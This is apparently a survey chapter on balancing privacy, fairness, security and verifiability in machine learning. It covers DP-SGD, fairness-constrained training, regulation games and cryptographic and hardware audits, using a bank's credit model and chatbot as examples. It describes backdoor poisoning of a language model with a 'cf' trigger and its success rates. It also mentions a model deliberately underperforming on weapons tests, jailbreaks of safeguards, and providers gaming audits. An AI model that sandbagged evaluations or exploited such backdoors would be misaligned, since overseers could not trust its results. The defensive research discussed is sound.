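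These drawbacks are moderate, but the task has only two possible answers. Writing a useful reply requires many predictions, so private training might reduce the quality of a chatbot's answers more. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, not the text that Llama learned from earlier. A guarantee for each conversation gives much weaker protection to a customer who appears in ten of them, just as a guarantee for each X-ray does for a patient who had several.

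The same experiment measured a side effect on backdoors. The team added a meaningless word, "cf", to some training examples and gave them all the label an attacker would want. The table shows how often the trained model then gave that label to text containing "cf".

| Poisoned examples | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
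| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

DP-SGD almost completely stopped an attack with 67 poisoned examples but had no effect on one with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues relate this to the guarantee's weakening as the number of poisoned records grows. The guarantee does weaken this way, but with 67 records and ε = 1 the limit given earlier is already a factor of $e^{67}$, which is too large to rule out any attack. Clipping and noise seem to have given much more protection than the guarantee does, so a developer should test for that protection rather than assume it.

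Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model scores as unlikely in context. It cut the backdoor's success to between 7% and 8% however many examples the attacker poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about two points. But an odd trigger word like "cf" is easy to detect, and an ordinary phrase would probably be harder. ONION might also delete dialect words or foreign names, but they did not test this. The bank could check by counting how many words the filter removes from each customer group's messages.

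### What system cards test

Developers report tests of new models in documents often called system cards, which mostly cover one risk at a time. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate chapters on misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and on loss of control over the model. Anthropic's older *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also lists separate assessments of policy violations, reward hacking, computer use and alignment.

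Some of the tests cover more than one risk. Google measures how well its safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical and biological harm withstand jailbreaks, which combines safety with security. It also considers whether the model might recognise a weapons test and deliberately do badly, which would make the results misleading. The shortcut penalty is the clearest example of an unintended interaction, because Google measured behaviour and reasoning together and had a run without the penalty for comparison.

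Comparison runs like this matter more than the order of the chapters. Running every test on the same finished model shows only how large each risk is with all the defences in place, not whether preference training caused a rise in bias or a filter caused a gap between dialects. Retraining a frontier model without each defence in turn would be far too expensive, but a developer can save versions between training stages, as Li and colleagues did, and switch filters on and off at little cost.

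### Which findings carry over

The link between memorisation and privacy carries over well to language models and image generators, and the consequences are worse when a model can repeat its training data. The eight-factor framework is less certain to apply, because some of its factors, such as distance from the decision boundary, have no clear meaning for a model that writes text.

Differential privacy's effect on small poisoning attacks carried over to one language model. Its unfairness to small groups might carry over too, because a dialect that is rare in the training data resembles a small group in a classifier. About 40 dialect prompts were enough to make an image filter much fairer, but DP-SGD almost erased the influence of 67 poisoned examples in a backdoor attack. It could erase the influence of 40 dialect prompts in the same way, so a developer who trains a filter privately might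 need many more of them, though neither team tested this.

Robust training exposes training records in image classifiers, but it is less clear that it will do so in language models. Robust image classifiers learn from altered copies of private records, whereas a chatbot's developer can use invented jailbreak prompts, which contain nobody's data. The risk would probably return if the developer built those prompts from real customers' messages.

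There is even less evidence on combining defences. Waheed and colleagues' language-model experiments covered only poisoning, and they applied ONION and DP-SGD separately. The bank could save a version of its chatbot after each training stage and run the same tests on every version: attempts to extract known customer details, stereotyped statements along with their opposites, and matched prompts in several dialects. It could then repeat the tests with each filter switched off.

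## How is the balance struck when requirements conflict?

When no model fully meets every requirement, someone has to decide what to give up. A developer can express that decision as a weighted sum or as a set of limits, and these methods can lead to different choices from the same candidate models.

### Weights or limits

For a bank that wants an accurate, private and fair credit model, the weighted sum is

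$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{err}(\theta)+w_p\,\varepsilon(\theta)+w_f\,\gamma(\theta)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the error of the model with parameters $\theta$, in percentage points, $\varepsilon$ is its privacy budget and $\gamma$ its fairness gap, also in points. The weights are exchange rates. With $w_p=0.5$, the bank accepts half a point more error to lower ε by one. The alternative is to seek the best accuracy within limits:

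$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{err}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varepsilon(\theta)\le\varepsilon_{\max},\quad \gamma(\theta)\le\gamma_{\max}$$

Vidal and Ferry describe the same choice in the search for simple models, where some researchers cap the number of features and others add a penalty for each one.

Suppose the bank has trained five models.

| Model | Accuracy | ε | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
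| A | 90% | 10 | 12 points |
| B | 88% | 8 | 5 points |
| C | 84% | 5 | 5 points |
| D | 83% | 6 | 7 points |
| E | 82% | 1 | 4 points |

Model D is worse than C on all three measures, so the bank can discard it. The other four form the Pareto frontier, because switching from any of them to another makes at least one measure worse.

With limits of ε = 8 and a five-point gap, the bank chooses B. If it lowers the ε limit to 7, B no longer qualifies and the bank has to choose C, which is four points less accurate. If it also lowers the gap limit to four points, only E meets both limits.

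The weighted sum never selects C. With $w_f=0.5$, it selects B when $w_p$ is below about 0.79 and E when it is above. The average of B and E has 85% accuracy, ε = 4.5 and a gap of 4.5 points, which beats C on every measure, so one of the two always scores better than C. But the bank can't obtain that average by choosing between B and E at random, because the worst-case guarantee would still be ε = 8. C may therefore be the right model for a bank that needs ε below 8 and can't accept 82% accuracy. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the general rule that varying the weights recovers the whole frontier if every objective is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but otherwise may recover only part of it.

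A fixed weight also suits ε badly, because the weighted sum penalizes every one-unit increase equally. Going from ε = 1 to 2 raises the worst-case factor from 2.7 to 7.4, a real loss of protection. Going from 9 to 10 raises it from about 8,000 to 22,000, but the guarantee already offered almost no protection at 9.

Limits have a different fault because they are all or nothing. A gap of 4.9 points passes and one of 5.1 fails, although measured gaps can vary by more than 0.2 points between training runs. The bank should at least look at the models just outside its limits before choosing.

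### Tracing the frontier

Developers often optimise one measure and treat the rest as settings to tune. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, object that this leaves a social choice to engineers. They would rather train models at many settings and show decision-makers the resulting frontier. Their main method, FairPATE, works in four steps:

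1. The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each.
2. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples, and the program adds noise to the votes. It skips examples on which the teachers disagree, because answering those would use more of the privacy budget.
3. The program also skips an example if the answer would push the gap between groups past the limit γ.
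4. The developer trains a "student" model on the labelled public examples and releases only that. The student applies the same fairness check to real queries, so it declines to answer some of them.

Suppose γ is ten points and the teachers have so far approved 24 of 40 women and 50 of 100 men. Approving one more woman would raise the women's approval rate to 25 of 41, or 61%. That is 11 points above the men's rate, so the program gives no answer.

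This check uses no extra privacy budget, because it relies only on votes that already contain noise. Balancing the private data before training does use some. Removing one person's record can change which other records the balancing step keeps, so one person affects more of the training data. For one such method and two groups, Yaghini and colleagues proved that the guarantee weakens from ε to $K\varepsilon$, where

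$$K=2+\left\lceil\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With a five-point limit (γ = 0.05), $K$ is 3, so a model trained at ε = 1 has a guarantee of only ε = 3. The stage at which a developer adds a fairness method therefore affects which compromises are available.

On the UTKFace photographs, with gender as the label and race as the group, FairPATE at ε = 3 answered 84% of queries when the gap between groups was limited to five points. With a ten-point limit, it answered 89% and was 1.5 points more accurate. The next table compares FairPATE with FairDP-SGD, the team's other method, which adds a weighted fairness penalty to DP-SGD. The developer chooses the weight and learns the resulting gap only after training.

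| Priority | Method | ε | Gap | Accuracy | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | FairPATE | 8.65 | 1 point | 83.8% | 78% |
| Fairness | FairDP-SGD | 8 | 1 point | 81.2% | 72% |
| Privacy | FairPATE | 2 | 13 points | 74.0% | 98% |
| Privacy | FairDP-SGD | 2 | 15 points | 75.3% | 99% |
| Accuracy | FairPATE | 10 | 20 points | 82.9% | 97% |
| Accuracy | FairDP-SGD | 10 | 10 points | 81.3% | 96% |

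FairPATE was more accurate when fairness was the priority than when accuracy was, probably because accuracy is measured only on the queries a model answers, and the fairer version declined 22% of its queries. A bank using it would have to send the declined applicants to a loan officer, and the reported gap doesn't include the officer's decisions. The fairness check also requires each applicant's group, which anti-discrimination law may not allow the bank to use, and its result depends on who applied earlier.

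A frontier also shows only the best of the methods tried. On coloured digits at ε = 1, with a ten-point gap, FairPATE was 73.8% accurate and FairDP-SGD 88.8%. A developer who had tested only FairPATE would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy they had to give up for privacy.

FAIRPLAI, a human-guided method from Sanchez and colleagues, lets people state their limits in ordinary words. It turns "moderate" fairness into a gap of at most five points and "moderate" privacy into an ε between 1 and 3. It then discards the models that break a limit, offers the most accurate of the rest, and records the choice and the reasons for it. In tests, it translated 86% of requests fully correctly, and participants matched limits to the right plain description 91% of the time. Plain words can still mislead, since "moderate" privacy at ε = 3 allows one person's data to change the probability of a result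 by a factor of about 20 in the worst case.

At ε = 1, the chosen models met their fairness and accuracy targets on three of five datasets. On student records, the fairness gap was six points, above the limit of five, and on a diabetes survey the model missed both targets. These results are hard to trust because the paper's accuracy figures conflict. For the census data, it reports 82% in this test, but elsewhere it reports 54% to 68% for private models and 51% for models that were both private and fair. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate. FAIRPLAI is a sensible procedure for choosing a compromise, but these experiments don't establish that good compromises were available.

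### Why most methods stop at three measures

FairPATE, FAIRPLAI and *Regulation Games* all cover accuracy, privacy and fairness. Few studies address other requirements, though a 2021 study by Franco and colleagues combined privacy, fairness and explanations for face recognition.

Tracing the frontier can require many models. With five settings for each requirement, two requirements need 25 models and five need 3,125, before any repeats. The models also draw on the same private records, so by the simplest accounting, publishing results for 25 models with ε = 1 each could use a total privacy budget of 25. Yaghini and colleagues found very similar frontiers for two sets of face photographs with the same task and groups, so a bank or regulator might trace the frontier on public data instead. However, the frontiers for other tasks had different shapes.

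A frontier also becomes less useful as measures are added, because it rules out fewer models. If 100 models had unrelated random scores, about 14 would be on the frontier with three measures and about 59 with six.

Finally, some requirements are hard to measure. A developer can set the privacy parameter ε before training, but accuracy under attack depends on which attack the tester uses, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation. In practice, a bank can set limits for most requirements and trace the frontier only for the two that conflict most.

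### When separate regulators set the penalties

One person choosing a point on a frontier is not how regulation works. A developer wants accuracy, while one authority may enforce privacy and another fairness. *Regulation Games*, by the same four researchers as FairPATE, treats this as a game with three players. The developer minimises

$$\mathrm{err}+\lambda_p C_p\max(0,\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\max})+\lambda_f C_f\max(0,\hat\gamma-\gamma_{\max})$$

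where $\hat\varepsilon$ and $\hat\gamma$ are the regulators' measurements of the model. $C_p$ and $C_f$ are the penalty rates they set, and $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_f$ convert a penalty into the amount of error the developer would accept to avoid it. This combines limits with weights, because the weights apply only once the developer breaks a limit.

Suppose the limit is ε = 4 and training at ε = 8 would make the model two points more accurate. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.3 points of error per unit of ε above the limit, it totals 1.2 points. That is less than the gain in accuracy, so the developer will break the limit and accept the penalty. At 0.6 points per unit, the penalty totals 2.4 points, so the developer does better by complying. A very high rate might drive the developer out of the market.

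In the simulation, the players take turns adjusting their settings along a frontier they can all see. After each round, the program trains a new model and corrects the frontier. Yaghini and colleagues proved that this process reaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone from the settings indicated by the shared frontier.

Without penalties, the developer ended up breaking the privacy or fairness limit in all four games. With penalties, moving first was an advantage. When the developer moved first, its models were on average five points more accurate and answered 5% more of the queries, but the fairness gap grew by two points and ε by 4. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the developer moves first unless technical standards set the thresholds.

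The penalties also affected each other. With both rates at 1, many of the developer's models exceeded the fairness limit by six points. Raising both rates to 3 ended the fairness violations, but the privacy violations got larger, and the regulators had to raise the privacy rate to 4.5. Two authorities that set fines without consulting each other could therefore push a developer from one violation into another.

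The equilibrium depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that regulators can measure ε, which is nearly impossible without access to the training procedure. It also assumes that everyone's data comes from the same source and that companies respond to fines in proportion to their size. Most of the results concern judging gender from photographs, and the researchers warn that recommendations for one task may not suit another. "Efficient" means only that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, which is true of every point on the frontier, including very unfair ones.

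### Choosing among equally accurate models

Some of these conflicts may cost little to resolve, because many different models can be almost equally accurate. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $\hat f$ is the best model and $L$ the loss, the set is

$$R(t)=\{f:\ L(f)\le L(\hat f)+t\}$$

where the tolerance $t$ usually corresponds to one to three points of accuracy. The set can be enormous. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) counted over two million near-optimal decision trees for one dataset, and about 52% of the people in it received conflicting predictions from them.

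A developer can search this set for a model that meets a further requirement. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* found some small decision trees that did as well on robustness, fairness or stability as models trained specifically for that property. But it evaluated each property separately, so it does not show that one tree can have them all.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that if an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists, a lender can hardly call its more harmful model necessary, so the law should require lenders to search for a better one. Sceptics reply that such a search might never end, since the next model could always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) responds with statistical tools for estimating how much more searching would help, so that a firm can show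 it has searched enough. However, the legal argument relies on disparate-impact law, and the CFPB no longer interprets the main US lending law as covering disparate impact.

Choosing among equally good models can't help everyone. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that structural bias can lead all of these models to rate some of the same qualified people as risky. To help those applicants, the bank needs better data or a different way of deciding.

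Keeping many good models also has a privacy drawback, which Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A bank with many models can switch when an attacker learns to fool the one in use. This works only if the replacement behaves differently. If the two models agree on 95% of the attacked inputs, switching can raise accuracy on them by at most five percentage points. But the differences that stop an attack from working on the next model also give an outsider more information about the training data.

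Suppose 1,000 models estimate the chance that one type of applicant will default. Suppose also that their average equals the default rate in the training data, and that a single estimate is typically off from that rate by 30 percentage points. By the formula from Hsu and colleagues, the expected error is at most 30 points for someone who sees one model, 9 points for someone who sees the average of ten, and 3 points for someone who sees the average of 100.

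Hsu and colleagues confirmed the effect with a reconstruction attack on sets of up to 200 trees, trained on 100 records. The attack recovered the records more accurately when the trees differed more. More data may reduce the danger to individuals. If one of $n$ records changes, every model stays in the set as long as the tolerance grows by $2/n$. For 100 records, that is two percentage points, as large as the tolerance itself. For the bank's 500,000 loans it is negligible, so the set as a whole would reveal little about whether any one borrower was included.

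They advise organisations to keep the set of models internal and disclose few of them. That seems right, though they don't discuss a drawback of switching models regularly. An applicant refused on Monday might have been approved on Tuesday by an equally accurate model.

### Who decides

Official guidance mostly leaves the choice to the organisation. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including security, privacy and fairness. It says that handling them one by one is not enough, because they usually involve trade-offs, and that organisations should resolve these openly and with good reasons. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or an order of priority.

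The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection gives more detail on procedure. An organisation should identify its trade-offs, look for technical ways to reduce them, make someone accountable for the final decision, document the reasons and review them over time. If it can't quantify a trade-off, it should still justify how much importance it gave to each side. Under this guidance, a named manager at the bank would sign off the choice between models B and C and attach the table.

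Neither document settles whether some requirements should never be traded against others. People who regard privacy and equal treatment as rights want minimum standards that hold no matter how much accuracy would improve without them. Their best argument is that the people harmed are different from the people who benefit. A past borrower whose record of missed payments leaks gains nothing from slightly better decisions about new applicants, yet a weighted sum of privacy and accuracy lets those better decisions offset the harm to the borrower.

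People who would weigh everything reply that setting a minimum already requires weighing benefits against harms, since otherwise there would be no reason to choose ε = 1 over ε = 2. Minimums can also be impossible to meet together. None of the five models above has both ε = 1 and a three-point gap, and the theorem on privacy and fairness shows that, under strict assumptions, no useful model can satisfy both requirements. Rejecting every model has a drawback too, since the loan officers who would decide instead also make unequal errors. European law doesn't fully support either side. The GDPR's preamble describes data protection as a right that is not absolute and must be balanced against other rights.

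Even with a fixed minimum, choosing the measure is part of the decision, because a model can pass on one measure and fail on another. A common rule of thumb, which Sanchez and colleagues include among their fairness tests, requires a protected group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the comparison group's. If a bank approves 10% of the comparison group and 7% of the protected group, the gap of three percentage points is within a five-point limit, but the ratio of 70% fails the rule.

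The argument about winners and losers seems strong enough to justify setting minimums for privacy and fairness, and weighing requirements against each other only among models that meet them. The objection about impossible combinations applies when no model does. In that case, the accountable manager can collect more data, keep the existing process, or lower a minimum and record why, but the developer should not make that decision by adjusting the weight given to a requirement.

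## How can outsiders check several requirements at once?

A bank may say that its credit model is private, fair and robust, but a regulator or applicant often cannot verify this independently. The bank could test one model and deploy another, or deploy the tested model with a different approval threshold. Some checks also need data that the bank may not share.

Customers of paid language models have the same problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without customers noticing, such as using a smaller model, cutting the reasoning effort or reusing an old answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not easily tell which model they were testing, because Anthropic's filters sent some prompts to a weaker one. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic kept all prompts for 30 days.

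### A fairness audit that needs applicants' ethnicity

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank approves ethnic minorities less often than other applicants. To measure demographic parity, the auditor needs each applicant's ethnicity and the bank's decision. To measure equalised odds, the auditor also needs to know who would have repaid, which the bank never learns about people it refused.

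Article 4a of the EU's AI Act forbids the bank from sharing the ethnicity data it uses to detect bias, which seems to rule out sending the records to an outside auditor. Instead, the auditor could write the test program, have the bank run it, and see only the totals.

The test needs many records. If the bank approves 80% of 1,800 majority applicants and 70% of 200 minority applicants, the gap is ten percentage points, but the margin of error is about 6.6 points either way, so the auditor can't tell whether the bank meets a five-point limit. With ten times as many applicants, the margin falls to about two points, and the same gap would clearly exceed the limit.

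The auditor must still trust the bank to run the program on the right model and records. Three methods can reduce this need for trust.

| Route | What it proves | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with inside access | What the auditor saw and tested | Experts' time, and exposing secrets to them | Whether the bank changes the model afterwards |
| Secure hardware | That a particular program ran on a particular model and dataset | Special chips, but usually little extra time | Errors in the program, and attacks on the chip |
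| Cryptographic proof | That a stated calculation is correct for a fixed, hidden model | For a language model's answers, roughly 40 to 100 times the computing | Whether the data were true and the test was a good one |

Inside access is the most flexible of these, but it requires everyone else to trust the auditor. An auditor who can read the code, question staff and retrain the model may find problems that nobody thought to test for.

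### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter, even if the machine's owner wants it to. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, run test programs inside one. The program computes a hash of the model and of the test data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hardware then signs

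$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(h(M),\,h(D),\,r\big)$$

where $h$ is the hash, $M$ the model, $D$ the test data and $r$ the result, such as a fairness gap. The signature also identifies the program that ran. A regulator can check it against the chip maker's certificate without seeing the model or the data. In the ethnicity audit, only the gap would leave the protected environment.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. These figures come from comparing two runs inside secure hardware, so they exclude any slowdown from the hardware itself. The largest model, an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters, took almost 11 hours to train inside the secure hardware on an ordinary processor.

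Signing single predictions is less efficient, because a signature takes about 30 milliseconds and a small model's prediction takes less than one. The hardware can instead certify a faster software key once, and that key can then sign each prediction. Duddu and colleagues report an overhead of 0.17% to 1.17% for this method, but their own timings give 17% to 117%, so they seem to have printed ratios as percentages.

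The method now works for much larger models. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined a secure processor with a secure Nvidia H100 graphics chip and tested language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the largest model took 268.8 minutes instead of 268.3 when the dataset fitted in protected memory. A chat session took 256 seconds instead of 227. A single answer took 43 seconds instead of 15, because measuring the model takes about as long for one answer as for a whole session.

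A signature proves that a program ran, even if the program was incorrect. Duddu and colleagues point out that a signed record of differentially private training could therefore come from a faulty implementation or one with a wrong guarantee. The method also relies on the chip makers. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not consider physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. This matters if the bank keeps the machine in its own building, because the party being inspected then has the best opportunity to tamper with it.

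### Cryptographic proofs

A bank can avoid relying on a chip maker by publishing a commitment, a short code that ties the bank to one model without revealing the model. It can then give a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a statement about the committed model is true without learning anything else.

This would suit the ethnicity audit. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes proving the demographic parity gap on 32,768 real US mortgage applications. This took 32 separate proofs of under four seconds each, or about two minutes in total. The proved gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true one. But such proofs cannot show that the lender recorded applicants' ethnicity correctly.

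Proofs for language models have improved quickly. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a far larger model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares FlashProve with a new system that proves whole replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies similar methods to training.

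| System | What it checks | Largest model (parameters) | Proving time | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | One token by default | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens of text a second, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | A whole reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Random samples of the work behind a reply | 0.6 billion at full strength | 450 seconds | Yes |
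| zkLLMPoT | Training | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token check, plus about half an hour to commit to the model | Yes |

According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the same text. Providers could limit the total proving time by proving a random 1% of replies. Sable's proofs cost about 6 cents per 4,096 tokens, but they gradually leak the model's parameters, so Solberg recommends them for models whose parameters are already public.

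FlashProve and Sable also require a version of the model that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in only 86% of positions. A fairness result for the original may not apply to the converted model, so an auditor must test the converted model. FlashProve-Next works with the original arithmetic, but at its default settings it would accept a reply even if almost half of the computation was wrong. Stricter settings need more samples and take longer.

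Proving a full training run is harder. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to verify one training step of a small image network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. Duddu (2026) concludes in *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems* that cryptographic methods are inefficient and secure hardware is the better choice. That still seems right for training, but FlashProve has weakened the case for using secure hardware to verify a model's answers.

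A valid proof can also certify the result of a poor test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider who knows the test data in advance can pass an audit with a model that performs badly on new data. Six of the nine published schemes it examines were at least partly vulnerable. The remedy is for the provider to commit to a model before the auditor tests it on fresh data. Since a signed result is only as informative as the test behind it, audits that use secure hardware probably need the same precaution.

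Each of the nine schemes certifies only one property. Four cover accuracy, three cover group fairness, one covers individual fairness (treating similar people similarly) and one covers differential privacy. A bank that wanted proofs of both fairness and privacy would have to combine two schemes, and none of the nine covers evasion.

### What tests on a finished model can show

An auditor with suitable data can estimate a finished model's accuracy and how much its error rates differ between groups. Auditors can also test claims that the model resists evasion, jailbreaks or membership inference by attacking it. A successful attack disproves the claim, but a failed one shows only that this attack did not work. Auditors need evidence about training to find out where the training data came from or whether the developer removed poisoned records.

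Differential privacy also needs such evidence, because it is a property of the training procedure. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that black-box audits, which examine only a procedure's outputs, cannot confirm any differential privacy guarantee. A training program could pass every such audit and still contain a hidden trigger that makes it release the training data.

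Tests can, however, refute a claimed budget. Let $T$ be the chance that a membership inference attack flags a record when it was in the training data, and $F$ the chance when it was not. The definition of differential privacy requires

$$T\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}F+\delta$$

Suppose the bank claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ. An auditor trains many models with one borrower's record and many without it, and the attack flags the record in 5% of the first set and 1% of the second. If the claim were true, the first rate could be at most 2.7%. So if there were enough runs to rule out chance, the claim is false and the true ε is at least 1.6. If the attack had flagged the record in only 2% of the first set, it would not have refuted the claim, but a stronger attack still might have.

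To support the claim, the bank has to document how it trained the model. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, a zero-knowledge proof that a developer used DP-SGD as promised. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a secure processor to monitor DP-SGD on ordinary graphics chips and reports only a modest slowdown.

Checking can take less computation than training when the loss is convex, as it is for a simple scoring formula. The method in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* needs $n$ gradients and $d\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ random numbers to check a model with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ records. For 500,000 loans and 30 parameters, that is about one pass through the data and 570 random numbers. The result does not cover neural networks.

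### Do separate certificates add up?

Certificates for different requirements can be combined only if they all refer to the same model. Suppose the bank proves that model A is fair, then trains it further to resist evasion and proves that the result, model B, is robust. Both certificates are true, but the bank may have no model that is both fair and robust. Laminator identifies each model by its hash, so a regulator would see that the two certificates refer to different models.

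Some guarantees still hold after a model is changed. If the bank prunes a differentially private model without using the borrowers' records again, the pruned model is just as private. But fairness and robustness can disappear, as robustness did when Duddu, Zhang and Asokan pruned their face model. The bank would therefore need to test the pruned model for fairness and robustness. To show that the privacy guarantee still holds, it would need a signed record linking the pruned model to the original. Chantasantitam and colleagues' method can sign similar steps, and signing the compression of an 8-billion-parameter model added about 40 seconds to a 13-minute job.

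A hash of the parameters doesn't cover the settings around a model. If the bank starts refusing applicants with a 4% estimated chance of default instead of 5%, the hash stays the same but the approval gap may change. Changing a chatbot's filters or hidden prompts can also alter its behaviour without altering the hash. The certificate should therefore cover the whole configuration, which is why FlashProve-Next includes hidden prompts and number formats in its commitment.

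Separate certificates leave gaps even when they all cover the same configuration of the model. Five tests with 95% confidence each may give only 75% confidence that all five results are right. A fairness test on ordinary inputs and an average robustness score do not show whether attacks succeed equally often against each group. Testing each attack separately also does not cover attackers who work together.

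Every update raises these questions again. Each retraining on the same borrowers' data also uses more of the privacy budget, even if every model has a valid privacy certificate. Participants at a meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* considered it feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running. Users could then tell whether an outside evaluation still applied to it.

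### Where policy stands

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out this assessment itself, with no outside assessor. Remote face recognition needs an outside assessor unless the provider fully applies the official technical standards. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, its changes don't require a new assessment if the first one already covered them.

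In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will also form internal safety teams and publish plans for technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. The plans will cover areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026).

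| Risk family | EU assessment of high-risk systems | Dated US commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Covered | Cybersecurity, though its scope is unclear |
| Privacy | Mostly indirect | Not named |
| Fairness | Covered, mainly through the training data | Not named |
| Transparency | Covered | Not named |
| Safety | Covered as risks to health, safety and rights | Covered |

It is also unclear what will count as an adequate audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces are by people in the audit business who could gain from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.
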